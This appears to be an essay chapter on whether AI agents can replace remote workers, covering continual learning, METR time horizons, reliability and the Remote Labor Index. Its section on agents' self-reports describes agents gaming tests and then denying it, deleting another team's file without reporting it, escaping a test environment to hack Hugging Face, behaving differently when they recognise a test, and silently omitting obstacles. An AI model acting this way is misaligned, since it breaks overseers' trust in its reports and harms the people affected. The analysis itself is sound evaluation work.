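Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context beats dedicated memory systems. Their figures clearly support this for notes and for the playbook. With GPT-5.4, however, searching a memory store did as well as keeping the full history, though the margins of error are wide, at 6 to 9 points either way. Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, has slightly different figures, and Claude Code matches the full history there on average gain.

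Even the best system captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement, though the true ceiling may be lower than the formula assumes, since nobody knows what a perfect learner would score on these tasks. Agents drew firm conclusions from the first few cases and kept them after feedback showed they were wrong. They also gave too much weight to recent tasks, and their memories filled up with outdated rules. Progress was clearest in sales forecasting and in a radio-monitoring series, where the agent had to remember transmitters that had gone silent. The best system learned almost nothing from the poker, codebase or disease-study tasks.

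Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at applying what it had learned to a changed situation, but systems that kept the full history were faster to pick up what was new there. Stronger models did not always learn more. Opus 4.7 gained less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, compared with 16.4% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

All these models date from early 2026 or just before, so newer ones may well do better. Each series also has only tens of tasks, and Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that changes its weights.

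### The objection that reading is not learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers for the Dwarkesh Podcast, made the best-known case that long context can't do what Aschenbrenner wanted. He had spent over 100 hours building small AI tools for his show, to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, although these are short language tasks that ought to suit a language model. It bothered him more that the results didn't improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things over many months, while the model began every session with the same abilities.

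Patel compares the way people have to teach a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In the analogy, the teacher sends each student away after one attempt and writes instructions for the next, who has never played. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became.

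Patel conceded that models do learn within a session. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and explained why, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph improved. That understanding disappeared when the session ended, and a summary did not fully preserve it. Even Claude Code would undo a hard-won improvement they had made together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that one could learn any white-collar job as readily as a person by 2032. Without that ability to learn, he thought, today's systems would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

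Edward Yang (2026), in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, asks what the missing knowledge consists of. Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a simple calculator program. Automated tests and crash reports would be absurd for a private script, but it would be negligent to leave the tests out of a product with real users. A senior engineer can tell which case applies, often from facts that nobody thought to mention. To learn such facts, an experienced engineer who joins a firm to lead a large project spends the first weeks reading code and documents, talking to people, watching colleagues deal with emergencies and doing small starter jobs.

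Yang considers three ways to give a model the same knowledge:

- Someone writes it all into the prompt. This might work for a clever enough model, but the person has to do it again for every project.
- The model gets instructions on how to find out for itself. These are reusable, but some of the answers exist only in people's heads, and general advice is less useful than specific facts.
- The model learns continually, as a member of the team. Even then it has to wait for events. Nobody can learn what happens when a feature goes live until it has gone live.

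The same point applies to Aschenbrenner's idea of compressing the month, since some of what a recruit learns comes from things that happen during that time, and faster reading does not make them happen sooner. Yang also doubts that people will let an agent behave like a new colleague. A user who asks for some code and gets questions about partner teams and the priorities for the half-year will probably find that odd. Similarly, colleagues at OpenAI already dislike requests for help from someone else's ChatGPT.

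In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published on the blog Second Thoughts in August 2025, Steve Newman is less sure what is missing. He suggests memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but admits that each is debatable. ChatGPT already had a form of memory, for instance. He compares AI to the computer graphics films he used to watch at an annual conference. Each year's images looked real until the next year's came out with better shadows or hair, and he saw what the earlier ones had lacked. If he is right, a list of limits like Aschenbrenner's can't be complete, because some gaps become visible only after developers have closed others.

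Newman summed up the present state by saying that "everything that current models do, they do in their first hour on the job." He doubted that a context window could replace learning on a large project, because longer windows are expensive and models can't recall, set aside and merge memories the way people constantly do. He was also sceptical of dividing a project among separate agents. When he finishes one part of a program, he has usually learned something small about the rest of it, and enough of these lessons can change the whole plan. If an agent stops running after finishing its part, what it learned is lost unless it wrote it down.

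### Replies to the objection

In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models can't reliably judge their own work, and they need more examples than people to learn the same thing. He saw both weaknesses as matters of degree, and both were improving. He thought some ordinary further training would probably be enough for Patel's transcripts and clips, but that nobody had yet made it into an easy-to-use product.

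Greenblatt also argued that better learning on the job was not yet the most urgent improvement, because in most jobs other weaknesses held models back first. In mid-2025 they could not match a programmer who had three hours. That argument was sound at the time but has since weakened, because agents have become much better at long programming tasks. Their remaining shortfall more likely comes from what they don't know about the particular firm.

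Another commenter, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, accepted the objection but disputed the date. He thought continual learning had an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected AI that is very good at programming to speed up AI research, and imagined developers retraining a model on fresh work experience every week, and later every day, until better methods arrived.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is also less sceptical than Patel. In his experience, once he works out how to make an AI do something, the method keeps working. This is a fair objection to Patel's saxophone analogy. Much of what an employee knows, unlike how to play an instrument, can be written down, and a model that follows a good written procedure today will follow it tomorrow. But the user still has to work out the procedure, which a good employee would do themselves.

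*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* makes the strongest version of the claim that notes may suffice. It argues that an agent can improve without changes to its weights if its memory system records outcomes, turns them into reusable procedures and learns from results which records to keep. This is still mostly a research programme, and its curves for how performance should grow with experience are synthetic illustrations. Asawa and colleagues' results are mixed evidence for the claim. Claude Code, which summarises its history, did almost as well as keeping that history in full, so the summaries lost less than Patel feared, at least in tasks made of text and numbers. But notes alone did worse, and no method came near the ceiling.

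Larger context windows have a similar record. Patel's account suggests that a never-ending session would solve part of his problem. Caching has made long sessions much cheaper than Newman expected, but results on the benchmark suggest that a model with its whole history in context still fails to learn the right lessons from it.

### Back to the weights

Aschenbrenner conceded in a footnote that there was no way to distil what a model learns in context "back to the weights". He hoped that reinforcement learning and similar methods would provide one. These methods have since made models much better at reasoning, but developers apply them before release, so they don't help a deployed model remember what happened a few days earlier.

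Over the past year, researchers have worked on helping models retain what they learn. Some methods train a model to behave without a document as it would with the document in its context. Others keep the main network fixed and add small sets of parameters that change quickly during use. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents another way for models to retain knowledge while they continue to learn. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) describes experiments in which a model repairs a damaged copy of itself and makes edits of its own, but repairing a damaged network is a different problem from absorbing a year of work at a firm.

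Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a training method the two have developed. He has a commercial interest in this claim, and most of the field treats the problem as open. There is also disagreement about whether solving it will take a breakthrough.

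Products have so far adopted the methods that don't change the model's weights. Customers can buy million-token context windows and cheap caching, Claude Code and Codex automatically summarise long sessions, and ChatGPT stores information about its users. Companies can pay to fine-tune a model on their own examples, but assistants that continually retrain themselves on a firm's work are still mostly research projects.

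### An analyst's first month

Suppose a furniture retailer hires a sales analyst, who after a month can produce the monthly report without help. The table lists six things the analyst has learned by then and how an agent could get each of them.

| What the analyst knows | Window | Search | Notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the firm defines an "active customer" | Yes, from the handbook | Yes | Yes, after looking it up once | Yes, but wrong as soon as the definition changes |
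| That one warehouse records prices in cents, which no document mentions | Only during the session in which the agent finds out | No | Yes | Possible, but wasteful for one fact |
| What a finished report looks like | Yes, from past reports | Yes, if it returns whole reports | Only in outline | Yes, with enough past reports |
| Why the team dropped last year's forecasting method | Only if someone recorded the meeting | Only if someone recorded the meeting | Yes, if the agent asks and writes down the answer | No, without a record to train on |
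| Which manager wants a warning before bad figures go out | No | No | Yes, once somebody explains it | Poor fit, because managers change |
| A sense of when a figure looks wrong | Partly, by comparing past months | Very little | Rules of thumb only | The best prospect, after many corrected reports |

An agent that starts on a Monday with the handbook and a year of reports in its context could learn the definition and the format within minutes, though models often fail to pick up a house style from examples. By the afternoon it would probably have run into the warehouse prices, as the agents in the database test ran into theirs. With a notepad, it would still know about them on Tuesday, and by then it would be ahead of any human recruit.

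Learning the forecasting method depends on whether the agent thinks to ask and whether a colleague takes the time to answer. The manager's wish for a warning is harder to learn about, because the agent has no reason to ask. A human analyst often learns such things by overhearing a conversation or by making a mistake once. The agent can learn from the same mistake only if somebody tells it what went wrong and it writes that down. The feel for a wrong figure takes longest to develop, because it comes from seeing which odd numbers turn out to be errors, and the accounts close only once a month for both the agent and the analyst.

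## Staying reliable over long tasks

A sales analyst's monthly report takes a few hundred small steps, such as finding files, converting prices and copying totals into a chart. One unnoticed mistake can spoil the report, however much the analyst knows about the firm. Aschenbrenner did not list reliability as a separate limit among his three ingredients, though he mentioned that longer thinking would require the habit of checking one's own work.

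### How small errors add up

The simplest model of a long task assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that errors are independent, and that any error spoils the result. The chance of completing the task correctly is then the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
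| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If errors are independent and any one of them fails the task, an agent needs about one-tenth the error rate per action to complete tasks ten times as long equally often. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 took Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 318 actions. To finish 95% of tasks that long, an agent would have to get about 99.98% of its actions right under these assumptions.

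Agents can repair their mistakes, so an error doesn't always ruin a task. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine errors in ten. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time, instead of the 37% expected if every error were fatal. The agents that translated Bun into Rust recovered from thousands of errors because the compiler reported each one.

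Reliability over a long task depends heavily on whether mistakes are easy to notice. A formula that crashes an analyst's spreadsheet gets fixed within a minute, but one that reads cents as dollars for a single warehouse produces a plausible total, and every later step builds on that total.

Errors also cluster by task, which breaks the assumption of independence in a second way. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded on about half of its attempts, but it passed about a third of the tasks every time and failed another third every time. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Many failures will therefore recur if the agent is run again.

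### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses an agent's reliability as a task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the five-step method.

1. Collect tasks. METR uses 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. Time people on them. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own trial runs.
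3. Run the agent on every task several times, and record each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. Fit a curve. It is an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
5. Read off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the two time horizons.

The curve in the fourth step has a simple form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

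Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the fraction is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. The curve then predicts that it passes about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones, and that it reaches 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and the result would depend too much on how it did the analysis. But an employer who wants work that is nearly always right cares more about the high-success end of the curve than about the 50% point.

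The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

### From four minutes to a working week

The table shows METR's estimates for some of the leading models since 2024. LessWrong user tdo (2025) collected the two 2025 estimates in *tdko's Shortform*. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so the 2025 figures are only roughly comparable with the others.

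| Released | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 4 minutes | 29 seconds |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | A little over an hour |

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on a new set of tasks, including much longer ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

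Growth has also sped up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal puts the latest figure at 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon, and in this table the gap has widened. The 50% horizon was between five and six times the 80% horizon for GPT-5, and about ten times for Opus 4.6.

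METR has repeatedly warned about its measurements at the long end of the scale. In January, METR (2026) said its set had relatively few tasks left that the latest models could not do. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. METR introduced the new tasks to address this.

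In a March 2026 METR analysis, Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 when the analyst left out the tasks that METR has made public. Human completion times are also noisy, with 80% of individual attempts falling within roughly a factor of three of the task's true length. The tasks that look longest are therefore often ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might cut those horizons by about 30%, but the analyst could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%.

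A better record on easy tasks can also lower a model's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, so the fitted curve has to slope gently, and a gentle slope keeps the predicted success rate high on long tasks. When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed everything under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

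An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowers them.

Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons was easier than METR's chart suggests, and the growth since 2025 was harder.

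### What "a week's work" means

A horizon of a week means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks in METR's set that take people a week. METR compares those people to a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the code would finish sooner, so a week-long METR task may take an experienced employee much less than a week. The tasks are also much tidier than ordinary work, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones.

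A working week is rarely one long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, however long they take in total. An analyst's week might consist of twenty jobs of about an hour each. An agent that succeeds on 80% of these will fail about four of them on average. If the failures are independent, it will get through a whole week without a failure about 1% of the time.

Across different kinds of work, task length may not predict success at all. The Remote Labor Index records how long each freelance project took the professional who did it. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported that agents' success on these projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased, rather than falling as METR's time-horizon method assumes. Agents still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they finished some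 digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center concluded that METR's method fits this work poorly.

Success rates on the index were low, so any decline with task length would be hard to see, and the Center says the pattern may change as models improve. In OSWorld 2.0, success did fall with length. Length seems to matter within one kind of work, where a longer task mostly means more of the same steps, but less than the kind of work does when tasks are as different as producing a piece of music and building a database.

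OpenAI's own research shows the same unevenness. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim doesn't establish how often the system succeeds. In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how agents perform on the company's research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model.

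If 46% is typical for tasks of that length, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work is around two to four hours, compared with METR's estimate of a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is even wider at 80% success. His ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. He calculates that METR-style estimates for the same models would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

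Those estimates are extrapolated from Epoch AI's general index rather than measured by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Naam also notes critics' objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But OpenAI has an incentive to present its agents favourably, and its own numbers are still far below the headline horizon.

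Models also fall short on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of the open-ended tasks that METR added in November. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

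### What agents report about their own work

A manager of remote staff can't watch them work, so the manager relies on what they report. The manager expects them to say when a file is missing, when they took a shortcut, and when they don't know an answer. AI agents fail to report each of these at least some of the time.

Cheating has already made one of METR's measurements unreliable. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same bare loop. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. According to Metavert, Sol's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted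 as success. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An automated monitor read the full record of each run and flagged actions that the rules prohibited or that went outside the permitted scope. The institute treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. For an employer, a denial is harder to forgive than a shortcut, because the worker's other reports then need checking too.

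By December the best models cheated much less. That month the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table adds figures for the Claude and Grok models from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

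| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent had freed the space, so a manager who checked only the result would have been satisfied.

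Developers can reduce this behaviour. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

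Low rates of misbehaviour in tests may not carry over to real work, though, because newer models often recognise that they are being tested. For this reason, Apollo Research, which evaluated GPT-6 Astra before its release, concluded that the model's low rates were not substantial evidence either way, according to the newsletter Transformer.

Omissions are harder to notice than cheating. If an analyst's agent can't open one warehouse's file and leaves that warehouse out of the total without saying so, it has done nothing forbidden, but the report is wrong and nobody has a reason to check it. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions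 in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so part of the remedy is telling the agent to report obstacles.

The third problem is guessing, which Artificial Analysis measures with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the test's "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59% gives about 18 wrong answers and admits ignorance 12 times. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort in November. In late October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

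Of these four models, the one that cheats least on Gray Swan's test also guesses most, so an employer can't choose an agent by a single honesty score. An agent that looks up facts in the firm's files will guess less than one that answers from memory, but only if it recognises that it needs to look.

### What supervision costs

People make mistakes too, and METR's March analysis cites research suggesting that they fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Firms manage this by checking new staff closely at first and less as trust builds. That works because an employee's past mistakes tend to show what kind to expect, and because employees remember corrections. An agent's record is a weaker guide, since the agent can fail a simple task after passing a hard one, and a model update can change its behavior.

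Suppose an agent produces 100 reports a week, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check each one properly. At $60 an hour, each check costs $20. The table shows the cost of finding one faulty report if the reviewer catches every faulty report by checking all 100.

| Reports with a hidden fault | Checks per fault found | Reviewer's time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes | $100 |
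| 4% | 25 | 8 hours 20 minutes | $500 |
| 0.8% | 125 | 41 hours 40 minutes | $2,500 |

As the agent improves, each remaining fault costs more to find. Checking everything is worthwhile only when a missed fault would cost more than the figure in the last column. Errors in a weekly sales summary usually cost less than that, so the firm can accept one occasionally. When the work is a tax return or a patient's dose, a missed fault would cost more, and the firm has to pay for 33 hours of review a week, nearly a full-time job, on top of the agent.

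Checking a sample takes less time but catches few errors. If 4 of the 100 reports are faulty and the reviewer picks 10 at random, there is a 65% chance that all 10 are fine. Several such weeks could pass before anyone learned that the agent had a problem. A reviewer who has just read 50 correct reports will also probably skim the next one.

Honest reporting would save far more time than a small gain in accuracy. If the agent marked ten reports as doubtful and those included all four faulty ones, the reviewer would need 3 hours 20 minutes instead of 33 hours. Even rare omissions and guesses matter because, if the agent doesn't disclose them, the reviewer has to check every report.

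A firm could also have a second agent check the finished work, much as the critic in a worker-critic loop checks it along the way. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted far more freelance work than human evaluators did, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order. A judge like that could help a firm choose between two agents, but not decide which pieces of work to accept.

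## Tests on whole pieces of paid work

A maths problem, a bug repair or an expenses form tests only one of the skills Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would need. To find out whether an agent can combine those skills, a tester can give it a whole assignment that a client once paid for and judge whether the client would have accepted the result. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to do this with freelance work. Epoch AI has done something similar with its own staff's work.

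### 240 projects from real freelancers

To collect the projects for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote jobs. The freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier jobs each, and most of the projects are past work they agreed to sell. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the job, and the finished work the professional delivered. The professional also reported how long the job took and what it cost.

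Mazeika and colleagues started with 550 projects and kept 240, from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The work includes 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Together the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth $143,991. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the median took 11.5 hours and cost $200, because a few very large jobs raise the average.

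This mix differs from that of most earlier agent tests, which concentrate on software, research and writing, where models are strongest. It still leaves out much remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require dealing with people; projects that involve physical labour, such as local photography; and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded most back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily inspect it in a web browser.

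An agent receives the brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the evaluators can open. A human evaluator then compares its work with the professional's and gives one of three grades:

1. The work does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is much worse, and a reasonable client would refuse it.
2. The work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
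3. The work meets the standard for grade 2 and is better overall than the professional's.

The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could satisfy its checklist and still fall below a professional standard. They therefore ask evaluators for an overall judgement with a written reason.

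Three evaluators judge each piece of work independently, and the majority decides. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page where Scale AI's research arm publishes the rankings, the evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. Agents failed almost everything when the index began, so evaluators could agree about this often by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time. The figure therefore provides little evidence of how evaluators handle close cases, which matter more as agents improve.

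The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 animation equally, so Mazeika and colleagues also measure money. "Dollars earned" adds up what the professionals charged for the projects that the agent completed. "Autoflation" is the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest acceptable method for each project ÷ total cost using people)

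Suppose professionals charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and an agent completes only the first, for $10. Its automation rate is 33% and it has earned $100. The buyer's total bill falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%.

### From 2.5% to about 16%

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, from a start-up of the same name, with an automation rate of 2.5%. The table shows how the best published score rose, and also gives the scores of the two other models the Center tested in July 2026. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240.

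| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some sources, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, the figure in the Center for AI Safety's original announcement. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. That score corresponds to 35 accepted projects out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 35 out of 240, or 14.6%. The Center and Scale Labs now list 15.8%, which matches 38 out of 240. The evaluators probably judged the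 remaining 22 projects later and accepted three.

The difference between the two figures is much smaller than the uncertainty in either. With 240 projects, chance could move a score near 16% by four or five points. Opus 4.8's five-project lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance, but Fable 5's lead over both is too large for chance to explain.

Better models are one reason for the sixfold rise, but the test conditions also changed. Each agent's budget per project rose from $30 in October 2025 to $50 by July 2026, or $150 for Fable 5, and the Center added a critic agent to review each draft. The agents also worked on a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs installed, including Blender for 3D work and Kdenlive for video. The Center reasonably wanted to measure what a model could do in a good setup, but the rise does not show how much the models alone improved.

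If every run had used its full budget, each accepted project would have cost about $600 with Opus 4.8, $800 with GPT-5.5 and $950 with Fable 5, while the average professional charged $633. The true costs are lower, because the Center set the budgets so that most projects would not reach them. But a buyer would also have to pay someone to identify the failures, and Fable 5 produced five for every success.

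Scale Labs' analysis of failed projects dates from when nearly every project failed. Some projects failed in more than one way, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Type of failure | Share of failed projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings or amateurish 3D models |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video that stops early, or missing files |
| File problems | 17.6% | Corrupt or empty files, or the wrong format |
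| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house whose design changes from one view to the next |

Better scaffolding can fix many of the incomplete and unusable files, since a critic that opens every file will notice an empty one. Poor quality is harder to fix, because the agent has to recognise poor work and be able to improve it. The early successes were mostly in sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports, finding data, and separating vocals from music.

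The newest model in Scale Labs' late-July ranking is Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 have come out since, so today's best agents would probably score higher. Outsiders can also examine only a small part of the test, because the Center keeps 230 of the 240 projects private so that developers can't train on them. This is probably one reason why Epoch AI's benchmark catalogue labels its *Remote Labor Index* entry "Not enough info", while other entries are labelled "Verified" or "Flawed".

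Fable 5's score of 16% can't be read as a fraction of one freelancer, because no single freelancer could do all 240 projects. An architect, for example, can't usually mix audio or animate an advertisement. If the projects were spread evenly over the 23 categories, a specialist who did every project in one category perfectly and none in the others would score about 4%. Fable 5 is therefore already broader than any individual the index draws on. But a firm hiring an architect needs someone who can do nearly all of the architecture, and an agent that succeeds at some projects across many fields does not meet that need.

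### A floor plan and a bathroom

One project the Center for AI Safety has made public is an architecture job. The client supplied twelve files, including a scan of the official property plan, photographs of the site and a set of measurements. The client wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts, and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom.

Each part depends on the one before. The agent has to read the walls and doors from an old scan, check them against the photographs and measurements, and draw the plan in a design program. The furniture has to fit the rooms in that plan. The bathroom images should come from a 3D model with the same dimensions, which a program renders by calculating how light would fall on each surface. If the agent misreads one wall in the scan, the furniture and the bathroom will be wrong too, even if the images look good.

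For this project, GPT-5.5 supplied a picture from an image generator instead of a render of its crude 3D model. A client would use the picture to choose tiles and the model to brief a builder, so the two have to show the same room. A client who looked only at the picture would not have discovered the problem until the builder asked for measurements.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the three models on this job, with a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed 3D model. The Center still judged that a client would not accept its work as finished, but does not say which fault was decisive. It does explain why it rejected Fable 5's work on another project, in which the client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, and images of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but up close the prongs (the small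 claws that hold the stone) were simple rounded shapes that a professional would not have delivered.

The third public example is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, for which the client supplied only a recorded voiceover. Newer models produced smoother animation that matched the voice better, but the Center rejected Fable 5's version of this too. In all three cases the agent produced the right kind of file and the result looked plausible at first. Someone who knows the trade has to examine such work to see what is wrong, which is also why automated grading failed.

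### Why the automated judge was too generous

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center had its automated judge compare the AI's work with the professional's. The Center set the judge's threshold for passing work using four earlier systems: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of these systems' work overall, and the Center adjusted the threshold until the judge also accepted about 3%.

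Then it ran the judge on two models that had played no part in setting the threshold.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
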